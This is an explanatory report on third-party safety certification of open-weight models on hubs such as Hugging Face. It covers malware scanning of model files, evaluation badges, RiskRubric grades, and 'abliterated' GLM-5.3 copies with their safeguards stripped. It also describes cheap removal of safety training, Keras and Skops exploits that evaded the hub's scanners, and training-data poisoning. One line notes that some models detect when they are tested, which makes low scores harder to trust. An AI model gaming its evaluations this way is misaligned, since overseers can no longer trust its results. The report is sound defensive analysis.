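# Third-Party Safety Certification of Models on Open Model-Sharing Platforms

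## Open model hubs and what a safety certificate would be

A model hub is a website where people upload and download AI models. The best known is Hugging Face, which began in New York in 2016. It distributes open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Under third-party safety certification, a body separate from both the developer and the hub would test a model and sign a statement of the result. The hub would then either show that statement beside the model or refuse to distribute models without one.

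"Open-weight" is a looser label than "open source". *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the information about training data that the definition requires. A certifier working only from the public files can therefore test how such a model behaves, but usually cannot inspect its training data.

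### One model from upload to use

The Chinese company Z.ai released its language model GLM-5.3 in the usual way, by creating a repository on Hugging Face and uploading the model's files to it. A repository is a page and a set of files that hold one model with its version history. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page has tabs for the model card (the developer's own description of the model), the files and their versions, and community discussion. Labels give the model's task, languages and licence, and visitors can filter the hub's listings by these labels.

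To run the model, a visitor can copy a few lines of Python from the page that fetch the weights from the repository and load them on the visitor's own machine. Someone without suitable hardware can instead use links on the same page to send questions to a copy that a company runs on its servers. That company can filter requests or cut a user off, but nobody has that control over a copy on the user's own computer.

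Other people then publish derivatives, which are models made by training an existing model further, merging it with others, compressing it or converting it to a new file format. Unsloth AI's *GLM-5.3-GGUF* is a conversion for programs that run models on personal computers. It is in a separate repository under a separate account, with its own files and download commands.

Some accounts have also changed the model's behaviour. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes several "abliterated" versions of GLM-5.3, whose makers had removed the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Stokel-Walker also cites tests in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, removed GLM-5.3's safeguards, after which it complied with every harmful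 request. A certificate for Z.ai's original would be badly misleading on one of these copies, even though their names are almost the same.

### Why nobody can recall a download

Once a user has downloaded the files, the model runs without any connection to the hub. The hub can delete the repository to stop new downloads from that page, but it cannot change or delete the copies people already have. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it for all users at once.

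In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an existing open model on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. He ran the model on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. As Gorwa and Veale recount in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, proposed keeping the model online but adding more disclaimers and removing the in-browser demo. Staff eventually blocked access completely, but the block did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

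Mirrors make removal even less effective, because a hub that deletes its own copy of a model cannot control how long other copies remain available. The website Pirate Face, for example, offers open models as torrents, files that users share directly with one another. It advertises that they "can never be taken down", although a torrent becomes unavailable when nobody shares it any more.

The hub's main chance to act is therefore when it distributes a model, and the time available is short. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring survey of platform activity that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A certifier that started on release day and took two months would finish after most of the interest had passed. For a certificate to reach most users in time, developers of widely used models would have to submit them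 before release.

Late removal still has some value. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering everyone a model with the safeguards already stripped out.

### How large the hubs are

Hugging Face had more than 18 million users, including over 200,000 companies, and more than 3 million models in September 2026, according to Huang in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). Huang is the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which has agreed to buy the platform. By December, the platform also held 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Spaces are applications that let visitors use a model in the browser without downloading it.

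Several other hubs matter, each with its own public:

- Kaggle, which Google owns, is a site for data-science competitions where members can also publish models.
- Civitai specialises in models that generate images.
- Ollama is a program for running models on a personal computer, with an online library from which one typed command fetches a model.
- GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, is a general store for software that also holds many models.
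- ModelScope, which Alibaba set up, is a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face.

For certification, the rate at which new models arrive matters more than the total. Public model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, a net gain of about 2,500 a day, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Many are derivatives. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer report, reports 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, with roughly 180 to 210 more each day.

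No certifier could examine 2,500 models a day in any depth, but downloads are so concentrated that certifying a small share of models might be enough. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of the models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. On those figures, about 44,000 certificates would cover nearly all downloads. In the spring, Hugging Face found that the top 200 models made up 49.6% of downloads.

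Download counts are a poor guide to risk, though. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for only 1%. Hugging Face notes that models with hundreds of millions of parameters support search, tagging and document processing, and that automated systems inflate the counts for small models. A certifier who checked the most downloaded models first would spend much of their time on models that nobody could use to plan a crime. A copy of a powerful model with its safeguards removed might have only a few hundred downloads but deserve attention first.

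### Two meanings of "safe"

People use "safe" for two properties of a model on a hub, and the two need different tests.

The first is that the files do not harm the user's computer. Some older file formats for weights can contain code that runs when the user loads the model, and an attacker can hide malware in that code. Hubs already scan for such malware.

A safety certificate could also mean that the model does not help people cause harm. A European watchdog found that seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Such a tool can have files free of malware, and a harmless translation model can come in a file that contains malware.

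Harmful behaviour is much harder to judge than malware. Malware has no legitimate place in a model file, so a scanner can look for it without knowing the user's intentions. Gorwa and Veale stress that models are tools with uses their makers did not choose. A model that writes attack code may serve a criminal or a company testing its own defences. One user who objected to the block on GPT-4chan also argued that "a model is a tool". A certificate of behaviour therefore has to name the harms it covers, because users could not tell from the word "safe" alone on a model's page which property someone had checked.

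### The terms, applied to one imagined model

Suppose a small company releases Heron-8B, an imaginary chat model with 8 billion parameters. Its weights take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it runs on a good desktop computer. The table gives the main terms, with an invented finding for each.

| Term | Meaning | Example for Heron-8B |
|---|---|---|
| File scan | An automated check of whether a model's files could run malicious code when loaded | The scanner found no malicious code. Nobody has looked at the model's answers. |
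| Evaluation | A test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a measured result | Heron-8B refused 460 of 500 requests for help with fraud, or 92%. |
| Audit | An examination of evidence against set criteria, which can include the developer's records and procedures as well as test results | The developer's records support its published scores, but it tested the model only in English. |
| Attestation | A signed statement that something is true, which anyone can make, including the developer | The developer signs a statement that it removed private medical records from the training text. |
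| Certificate | A signed statement by an independent body that a named model version met stated criteria on a stated date | The certifier signs a statement that version 1.2 met its criteria on fraud and malware on 1 December 2026. |
| Accreditation | Recognition, by a public or standards body, that a certifier is competent and independent | A national body has approved the certifier to test chat models. It has not examined Heron-8B. |

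To decide whether a model passes an evaluation, someone has to set a threshold and justify it. Until then, Heron-8B's 92% could be a good or a bad result. It also matters who ran the test and for what purpose. Stokel-Walker reports that the account Audnai, which publishes stripped models on Hugging Face, claims one of its GLM-5.3 versions refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests in Audnai's own tests. This is also an evaluation of safeguards, but the low score is what attracts buyers of an "unrestricted" model.

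The version and the date in a certificate limit what a user can conclude from it. If the company releases Heron-8B version 1.3 in January, the December certificate for version 1.2 does not cover it. The certificate also does not cover a compressed copy that a hobbyist makes from version 1.2, since nobody has tested whether that copy still refuses the same requests.

Accreditation gives people a reason to trust a certifier. Formal arrangements for it are at an early stage in AI. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop held by its AI Office, which is still far from a register of approved certifiers. The workshop covered the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the class with the heaviest duties under EU law.

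### Four parties and two options

Certification on a hub involves four parties. The developer makes the model and submits it for testing. The certifier tests it and signs the certificate. The hub checks that the certificate is genuine and belongs to the files on the page, then decides how to act on it. The user reads the certificate and decides whether to download the model. Derivative models are often uploaded by someone other than the original developer, in which case the uploader would have to seek a new certificate.

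One option is for the hub to display certificates and leave every model available, certified or not. This places little burden on developers of uncertified models, but it protects only users who look for a certificate and care about the result. Someone who wants a model without safeguards can still download an uncertified one.

A hub can also require a certificate before it distributes a model. This affects even users with bad intentions, at least on that hub. But it puts the whole burden on uploaders, and with 2,500 new models a day, requiring a certificate for every upload would exclude most of the students, hobbyists and small firms who use the hub now. A workable requirement would have to apply to only some models, and someone would have to decide which ones.

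No major hub appears to require independent certification of a model's behaviour as of December 2026. The evidence is clearest for Hugging Face, where pseudonymous accounts publish stripped models with only their own test results. The hub's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down a GLM-5.3 version that its maker had openly marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found similar models still online in November. This rule concerns a model's purpose, and in that case the hub enforced it after the upload.

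The evidence for the other hubs is older. Gorwa and Veale studied Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai and described four ways the industry was responding to demands for moderation: licences, restrictions on access and use, automated moderation, and open development of policy. They did not list certification by an outside body. This evidence is weaker because hubs may have changed their rules since 2024.

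Hugging Face's sale to Nvidia does not suggest that certificates will be required either. Huang says Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things, and promises that Hugging Face will keep supporting open models "from every model builder". Hugging Face could display certificates and keep that promise, but it could hardly do so if it turned away every developer without one.

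## What hubs check and display now

Without certificates, visitors to a model's page have to rely on what the hub and the uploader show them. On Hugging Face, this is mainly the results of automated file scans, some test scores, and whatever the developer chose to write about the model. The file scans are the most developed of these, and outside companies already do much of the scanning. But the scans check only for malware and don't test the model's answers.

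### How Hugging Face scans files

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone saves a change. The scan can take a few minutes. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. If ClamAV finds an unsafe file, the hub warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. Cisco has agreed to supply the scanning for all public files, using a version of ClamAV with detection rules adapted to the hub.

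ClamAV misses a kind of attack common in model files. Many model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving an object. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object, and an attacker can add instructions that import and call a function.

Hugging Face's second check, picklescan, reads the file's instructions without running them and extracts the list of imports. The hub shows this list beside the file and highlights anything suspicious. An import from a numerical library is normal, but a model rarely needs to import "exec", a function that runs any text as Python code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user.

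Two security companies also scan the files with their own software. One of them, Protect AI, has done so since October 2024, according to its update *4M Models Scanned*. Its scanner, Guardian, compares files with a list of known threats in pickle, Keras and other formats. By April 2025 it had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to a Hugging Face report cited in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025).

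The other company, JFrog, tries to reduce false alarms. Its scanner first looks for code that would run when a model is loaded, then analyses whether that code is malicious, since harmless models can contain code too. JFrog gives the example of a harmless pickle file that the scanners then in use on Hugging Face flagged as unsafe.

In October 2025 Hugging Face added results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. When VirusTotal detects an unsafe file, visitors can follow a link to a public report, according to Neowin's *Open-source AI platform taps VirusTotal to ensure safety of downloads*.

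Hugging Face reduces the scanners' results to one label, the most severe. A visitor sees "Unsafe" if one scanner returns "Unsafe" and three find nothing, and "Safe" if no scanner raises a warning.

### Kaggle and PyTorch Hub

Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues compared in 2025, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads. Kaggle relied on standard file formats and on its online notebooks, which run a model on Kaggle's computers, isolated from the user's own. This isolation protects people who try a model in a notebook, but not people who download it.

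PyTorch Hub loads models from GitHub repositories and does not store them itself. A single command fetches a repository and runs its loading code, without scanning the files or checking that they are intact. The PyTorch team keeps an official list of models, but the command works with any public repository. Because the files never pass through a central store, a certificate would have an effect only if the program that loads the model checked for it.

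### Untested files with a "Safe" label

Digregorio and colleagues also tested how well Hugging Face's scanners catch new attacks. They had discovered six vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, each of which let a model file run any command on the computer that loaded it. Keras is a popular library for building neural networks. Skops is a format for sharing models made with scikit-learn, a library for more traditional machine learning. Hugging Face itself introduced Skops in 2022, and the format is described in its documentation as offering "secure persistence".

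Keras's newer format and Skops both describe a model in structured text instead of a pickle. The loading program has to turn that text back into working code, though many people consider the formats safe because text does not run by itself. Most of the vulnerabilities were gaps in the checks during this conversion. In one Keras attack, the description named a function for running system commands where the name of a layer belonged, and Keras ran it. In one Skops attack, Skops checked one part of a function's name but ignored that part when it looked up the function to call.

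Several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public, the researchers uploaded an exploit for each one with Hugging Face's permission. They did not disguise the files. For comparison, they also uploaded five Keras models, some with a Lambda layer, which can hold arbitrary Python code. ClamAV found no issue in any of the eleven files, and picklescan classed them all as "not a pickle", so the label depended on Protect AI and JFrog.

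| Test file | Protect AI | JFrog | Label shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit: system command in place of a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras exploit: model turns off Keras's "safe mode" | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Keras exploit: malicious Lambda layer in the older HDF5 format | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer in the newer .keras format | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
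| Two exploits in the .skops format | No issue | "not a model" | Safe |
| Malicious pickle with a name ending in .skops | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two harmless models with a Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two harmless models without a Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Using the most severe result as the label helped in several cases. Only Protect AI caught the first exploit, and only JFrog caught the malicious Lambda layers. But JFrog also wrongly reported malicious code in the two harmless models with a Lambda layer, and under the same rule that one scanner's mistake was enough for visitors to see "Unsafe".

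Picklescan flagged the real pickle file as malicious when the researchers uploaded it with a name ending in .pkl or .pt, but missed it when the name ended in .json or .keras.

The most worrying result is that Hugging Face showed "Safe" on two .skops exploits that would have given an attacker control of the user's computer. None of the scanners supported the format, even though Hugging Face had promoted it. Protect AI still returned "No issue", JFrog returned "not a model", and the hub treated neither result as a warning.

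The eleven test files were chosen to probe weak points, so they cannot show how often the labels are wrong across the hub. The makers of Keras and Skops have also fixed all six vulnerabilities, although many people still install old versions of Keras. The tests did not cover VirusTotal. The gap for Skops may remain in at least one scanner, since JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* does not list .skops among the file types that JFrog supports.

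The researchers then surveyed people who work with machine learning, without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 53 respondents who had shared or loaded models, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face. The wording of a setting also mattered. Respondents rated their comfort with loading a Keras model at 4.5 out of 10 with "safe mode" off and 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. Google's security team had told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection, and conceded that it was "maybe a poor name".

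The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and personal contacts, and they treat the results as indicative only. Still, the effect of "safe mode" was large, and the participants had practical experience. Less experienced users would probably trust a reassuring label at least as much.

A hub should therefore never present "not tested" as "passed". For file scans, it could show "Safe" only when at least one scanner that supports the format has finished and found nothing, and "not scanned" in every other case without a warning. Safety certificates should follow the same rule. If a certifier tested only in English whether Heron-8B, the imaginary chat model, helps with fraud, the model's page should mark other languages as "not tested" so that a single green tick doesn't seem to cover them. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who collect AI test results, already does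 this in its public database, where missing values appear as "not reported".

Mistakes in a label also affect people who never see it. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives companies a ready-made rule that rejects any model Hugging Face's scan has not marked "SAFE", and the two .skops exploits would probably have passed that rule.

### Test scores and the word "verified"

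Hugging Face introduced a standard way to display test scores in February 2026. Papers, model cards and evaluation sites often gave different scores for the same model, and the company wanted to bring those scores together (Hugging Face, *Community Evals*, 2026).

Each score is in a small text file inside the model's repository. The file must give the benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), the task and the result. It can also include the date, notes on the set-up and a link to the full logs. The hub shows the score on the model's page and adds it to a ranking on the benchmark's page.

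Anyone can submit a score for someone else's model by opening a pull request (a proposed change) on its repository. The score appears with a "community" badge while the pull request is open. The model's author can remove the score by closing the pull request, and can also hide results. This may be acceptable for ordinary benchmark scores, but a safety certificate could not work this way because a developer could remove a bad result.

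According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a "verified" badge requires a token, a code that proves where the test ran. The test must run on HF Jobs, the company's own computing service, and use Inspect AI, an open-source program for evaluating models. These requirements make scores hard to fake and let other people repeat the test. But they don't require an outsider to run it, so a developer could apparently earn the badge by testing its own model.

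The EvalEval Coalition also uses "verified", but in a different sense. Its website, Evaluation Cards, gathers results from many sources and points out what is missing from each. According to the coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, the tick confirms that an organisation submitted the result through its own Hugging Face account, so a "verified" result can be a developer's own claim about its model.

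Suppose the company behind Heron-8B runs GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on HF Jobs and gets 41%. The score could then receive a "verified" mark on both sites. Users would know that the test ran and that the company submitted the score, but not whether Heron-8B helps people commit fraud. A much higher score might be a reason to test the model's safety more closely, since scientific knowledge can help someone plan a crime.

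The choice of benchmarks further limits what these scores show about safety. Hugging Face's first three, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, all test knowledge and reasoning. The EvalEval Coalition has written a converter that copies results from its own database to Hugging Face. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* lists the four benchmarks the converter handles, none of which is a safety test: the same three and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

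Most published scores also lack the details needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether they included a few basic settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how much the answers vary. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the scores. Where a developer and an outside evaluator both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of these settings, while the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of them on average.

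Scores from a second party are also rare. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In the 181 cases where Reuel and colleagues could compare figures from several organisations on the same measure, 94 differed by more than their 5% threshold. Some of these differences may come from chance or different settings, but a certifier would still have to repeat the tests before putting published scores in a certificate.

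Evaluation Cards shows such gaps but does not grade models or set a pass mark. A certifier could use it to see which tests others have already run, but would still have to decide which results are good enough.

### What developers write about risks

Developers can also describe a model's risks in the model card, but few do. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 456,545 models on Hugging Face that were ready for use. Only 15.9% had any documentation of an evaluation, and 2.2%, or about 10,000 models, had any documentation of risks.

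These figures describe the hub in June 2024 and count every model equally, regardless of how often it is downloaded. Documentation may well be more common among widely used models. The study checked only whether documentation existed, so the 2.2% may include cards with little useful information.

In a smaller group of 7,902 models, those with a documented evaluation were more likely to have documented risks too. But among 789 models that competed on Hugging Face's main leaderboard for language models, those with higher scores were less likely to have documented risks. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competition for high scores can draw attention away from safety. The study cannot prove that this is the cause, but its findings are a reason not to use a model's rank as a substitute for a safety check.

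Developers may also leave out a model's risks because describing them takes effort. The study cites Hugging Face research in which people who filled in model cards found the risks section the longest and most difficult. A certifier would often have to start without any account of the model's risks from the person who knows it best.

### RiskRubric's outside grades

RiskRubric, a free service that grades AI models from A to F, comes closer to third-party certification than anything on the hub itself. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, launched it with Noma Security in September 2025, with help from Haize Labs and Harmonic Security. It covered "hundreds of LLMs" at launch, according to Cloud Security Alliance and Noma Security's *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (2025). That is a tiny fraction of the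 models on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) describes how RiskRubric tests models. Each model undergoes more than 1,000 checks for consistent answers and more than 200 attempts to break its safeguards or slip it hidden instructions. Noma's software also scans the model's code, further tests cover privacy and harmful content, and a documentation review covers training data and methods. RiskRubric converts the results into six scores from 0 to 100, for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation, and combines them into a letter grade.

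In September 2025, total scores ranged from 47 to 94, with a median of 81, and 54% of the models received an A or a B. Safety scores varied more than scores in any other category.

Because of this variation, a combined grade can hide a poor safety score. If the six scores counted equally, a model with 40 for safety and 95 for everything else would have a total of about 86, well above the median. Hugging Face suggests that companies could require a minimum total, such as 75, before they use a model, and this one would qualify. However, RiskRubric also publishes the separate scores, and users can filter by them.

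The scheme was still active in mid-2026. In June the Cloud Security Alliance released its *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), which calculates risk from how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do and how often it succeeds in tests. In *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026), published a few days later, the Alliance promised a second version for the third quarter. This version was to add scores from Deloitte Italy, PointGuardAI and Tumeryk, and show how much confidence users should have in each assessment. It is unclear whether it came out on time.

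Tumeryk, one of the new scorers, also helped write the rules. *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Tumeryk's chief executive co-authored the concept paper for the second version. This need not bias the grades, but a formal certification scheme would have to decide whether to allow scorers to help write the rules.

### How moderation has changed since 2024

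Hubs also decide which models to remove. In 2024, Gorwa and Veale described the companies as making these decisions case by case, with little guidance from the law. Hugging Face's staff debated GPT-4chan on the model's public discussion page. GitHub had to make rules for hacking tools that security researchers also need, and later for software that creates deepfakes. Civitai had to deal with large numbers of models that people used to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

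Gorwa and Veale doubted that the hubs' solutions were adequate. They called many of the safety features that developers built into models "quite flawed". They also questioned whether hubs could keep relying on licences that forbid harmful uses.

Since the GPT-4chan case, Hugging Face has adopted the content policy that it enforced against the GLM-5.3 version advertised for cyberattacks. It also lets outside companies assess files and displays their findings on model pages, but it has no comparable arrangement for a model's behaviour. The advertising made that GLM-5.3 version easy to recognise. If someone uploads the same weights with a neutral description, the hub has much less evidence to act on, because none of its routine checks tests what the model will do.

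## Deciding what the certificate should claim

Before testing a model, a certifier has to decide what the certificate will promise. "This model is safe" is too vague to test, but five narrower claims are possible, from weakest to strongest:

1. The files are clean and come from the named developer.
2. The documentation is complete and accurate.
3. The model behaves acceptably as shipped.
4. The model still behaves acceptably after realistic attempts to modify it.
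5. The model lacks the capability for a specified severe harm.

A certificate should list each of its claims separately, because a stronger claim does not include the weaker ones. A model that could never help anyone build a weapon may still give dangerous medical advice.

### Clean files and accurate documentation

A certifier needs results from scanners that can read the file format to show that files are clean. It can show where the files came from with a digest, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file does. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) describes an attack in which someone alters a model's weights and redistributes them under the original name on a website that looks genuine. Users can detect the swap by comparing digests, but not everyone knows how or does so routinely.

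This claim protects anyone who loads the model, but it doesn't cover the model's answers, including harmful behaviour that someone planted during training. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it receives a particular prompt. If that happened, the developer's own files would still pass every scan and match their digests.

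To check a claim about documentation, the certifier compares the developer's records with the model card and with repeated tests. Some developers publish much more to check than others. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models whose development was led by Swiss universities. The developers also published the training code, intermediate versions and a list of all the training datasets. The American company Thinking Machines published far less about Inkling, its first open-weight model. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in the model's training data documentation.

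If the training data is secret, the certifier has to rely partly on the developer's word. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove that a developer left certain data out, but they need far too much computing power for large models (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

Accurate documentation helps companies choose a model and other developers build on it, but it does not make the model safer. A model that produces ransomware on request would still qualify for this certificate if its developer accurately disclosed that behavior.

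### Acceptable behaviour as shipped

Most people would probably expect a "safe" chat model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The evidence comes from test conversations with both kinds of request. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports that its open model Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

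The claim is meant for people who use the model without modifying it, such as a school or a small firm with a customer chatbot. It covers only the settings the certifier tested. The Apertus 1.5 models, for example, accept images and audio as well as text and have an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. A certifier who tested only typed questions with thinking switched off would miss much of what users can do with them.

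### Why open weights change the question

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter out harmful requests and answers, and it can also train the model to refuse. People who download the weights can run the model without the filters. The refusals are built into the weights, but further training can remove them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 of computing.

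Some developers try to make safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues note that researchers often report defences that withstand thousands of examples of hostile training. When other researchers attacked the defences, even the best withstood only several hundred training steps. This is a good reason to have an outsider test any claim that safeguards resist removal.

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to remove them themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can download and run it. Z.ai helped produce the framework, and copies of its own GLM-5.3 without safeguards soon appeared on Hugging Face.

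A certificate based on refusals therefore protects ordinary users but is weak evidence about deliberate misuse. That protection is still worth having because many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Filters that come with the weights can also prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated misuse, according to Tse and colleagues. But Thinking Machines, itself a developer, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals are not a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

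### What the reviews found

The main reviews from 2025 and 2026 agree that safeguards for open-weight models are not yet reliable. In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues called the techniques "immature". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed evidence of how well they work in the real world as a key gap. Casper and colleagues doubted whether developers could yet make models resistant enough to matter, since even an attack with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

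*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., July 2026) reported that testing models after malicious retraining was still "uncommon in practice" and that nobody yet knew how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously.

Yoshua Bengio helped lead or write all four of these reviews, and Stephen Casper worked on at least three. The reviews' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent reviews would be, although the experiments they cite come from many research groups.

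The most promising safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. In one experiment, a model trained without text about biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models given fixes after training. But Casper and colleagues report that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for simple tendencies such as toxic language, and that one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it.

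Few developers report how their models behave after modification. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of sixteen model families. Ten were popular language models released in 2025, and six were image and video generators, chosen because people commonly use such models for deepfakes. Only gpt-oss came with a report of tests on deliberately modified versions. None of the documentation mentioned training to resist modification. For eight families, it mentioned selecting training data for safety, in some cases in no more than three sentences.

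Some developers may have run the tests without reporting them. The survey covered models released up to October 2025, and Thinking Machines has since published a summary of such tests for Inkling. Still, a certifier who relied only on public documents could rarely make any claim about modified versions.

### Acceptable behaviour after modification

A certifier can support a claim that a model's safeguards survive modification only by modifying copies of the model and retesting them. Toh and Jain call the survival of safeguards "the test that matters for any open-weight release", because an evaluation of the original model does not carry over to its derivatives.

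No certifier can try every possible change to a model, so the claim should state which kinds of change the certifier tried and with what resources. A model might withstand a week's work by one skilled developer but not a month's work by a professional team. A claim based on the smaller effort would not cover the larger one, or any method invented later.

The claim is most useful to companies that adapt models for their own purposes. Tse and colleagues note that further training on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A clinic that trained a model on its appointment records, for example, would want to know whether the model still refused dangerous requests. A certifier could test for this kind of accident now, but the evidence suggests that most current models would fail a test against deliberate attacks.

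### No capability for a specified severe harm

For the most serious harms, a certifier can test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions gave no help beyond what existing open models offered. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

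This claim mainly serves people who may never use the model but could suffer if someone else misused it. It also gives the hub evidence that still applies when someone removes the safeguards. It covers only the harms it names, and it is unsuitable for some common ones. Any model that writes fluent English can write a fraudulent email, so a certifier could not honestly claim that a useful chat model lacks the capability for fraud. For that kind of harm, the certifier has to make a claim about the model's behaviour instead.

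It is also hard to prove that a capability is absent. If a model fails all 20 hacking exercises in a random sample of similar tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could still be about 14%, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Some models can also tell when someone is testing them, which makes a low score harder to trust.

Developers often make a weaker, relative claim instead. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open models. Reflection gives Beam a "Limited" rating for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The rating means Beam does not materially expand these threats compared with similar open models, or shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

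Beam knows a fair amount about biology despite its "Limited" rating, which readers could mistake for "incapable." It scored 48.5% on a test of molecular biology, on which 33% is enough to beat the median expert. The test covers routine laboratory knowledge, so the score does not show that Beam could help someone make a weapon.

Relative claims can also hide a gradual rise in risk, because each new model becomes part of the comparison for the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up even when each release looks acceptable by itself. A certificate that includes a relative claim should therefore name the models compared and give the date of the comparison.

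### A pass mark, a grade or the results

A pass mark is the easiest result for a hub to act on, but it can turn a small difference into a large one. The imaginary Heron-8B, which refused 92% of fraud requests, would pass at a threshold of 90% and fail at 95%. Even the pass at 90% would be uncertain. If the 500 test requests are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate runs from about 89% to 94%.

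A certifier should set one threshold for refusing harmful requests and another for answering harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would pass a test of refusals alone. Reflection saw a trade-off between the two while training the model it used to teach Beam safe behaviour. In one stage, that model's score for refusing harmful requests improved by 8.3%, while its score for answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%.

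Letter grades give more information than a pass or fail, but a combined grade could hide a poor result, as with RiskRubric. If a model earned an A for its behaviour as shipped and an F for its behaviour after modification, an average of C would mislead both a school that uses the original and a company that plans to retrain it.

Grades work better when each one leads to a different decision. Tse and colleagues propose a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release. To be green, a model must pose an acceptable risk even if someone publishes an uncensored version, so reliably refusing harmful requests is not enough.

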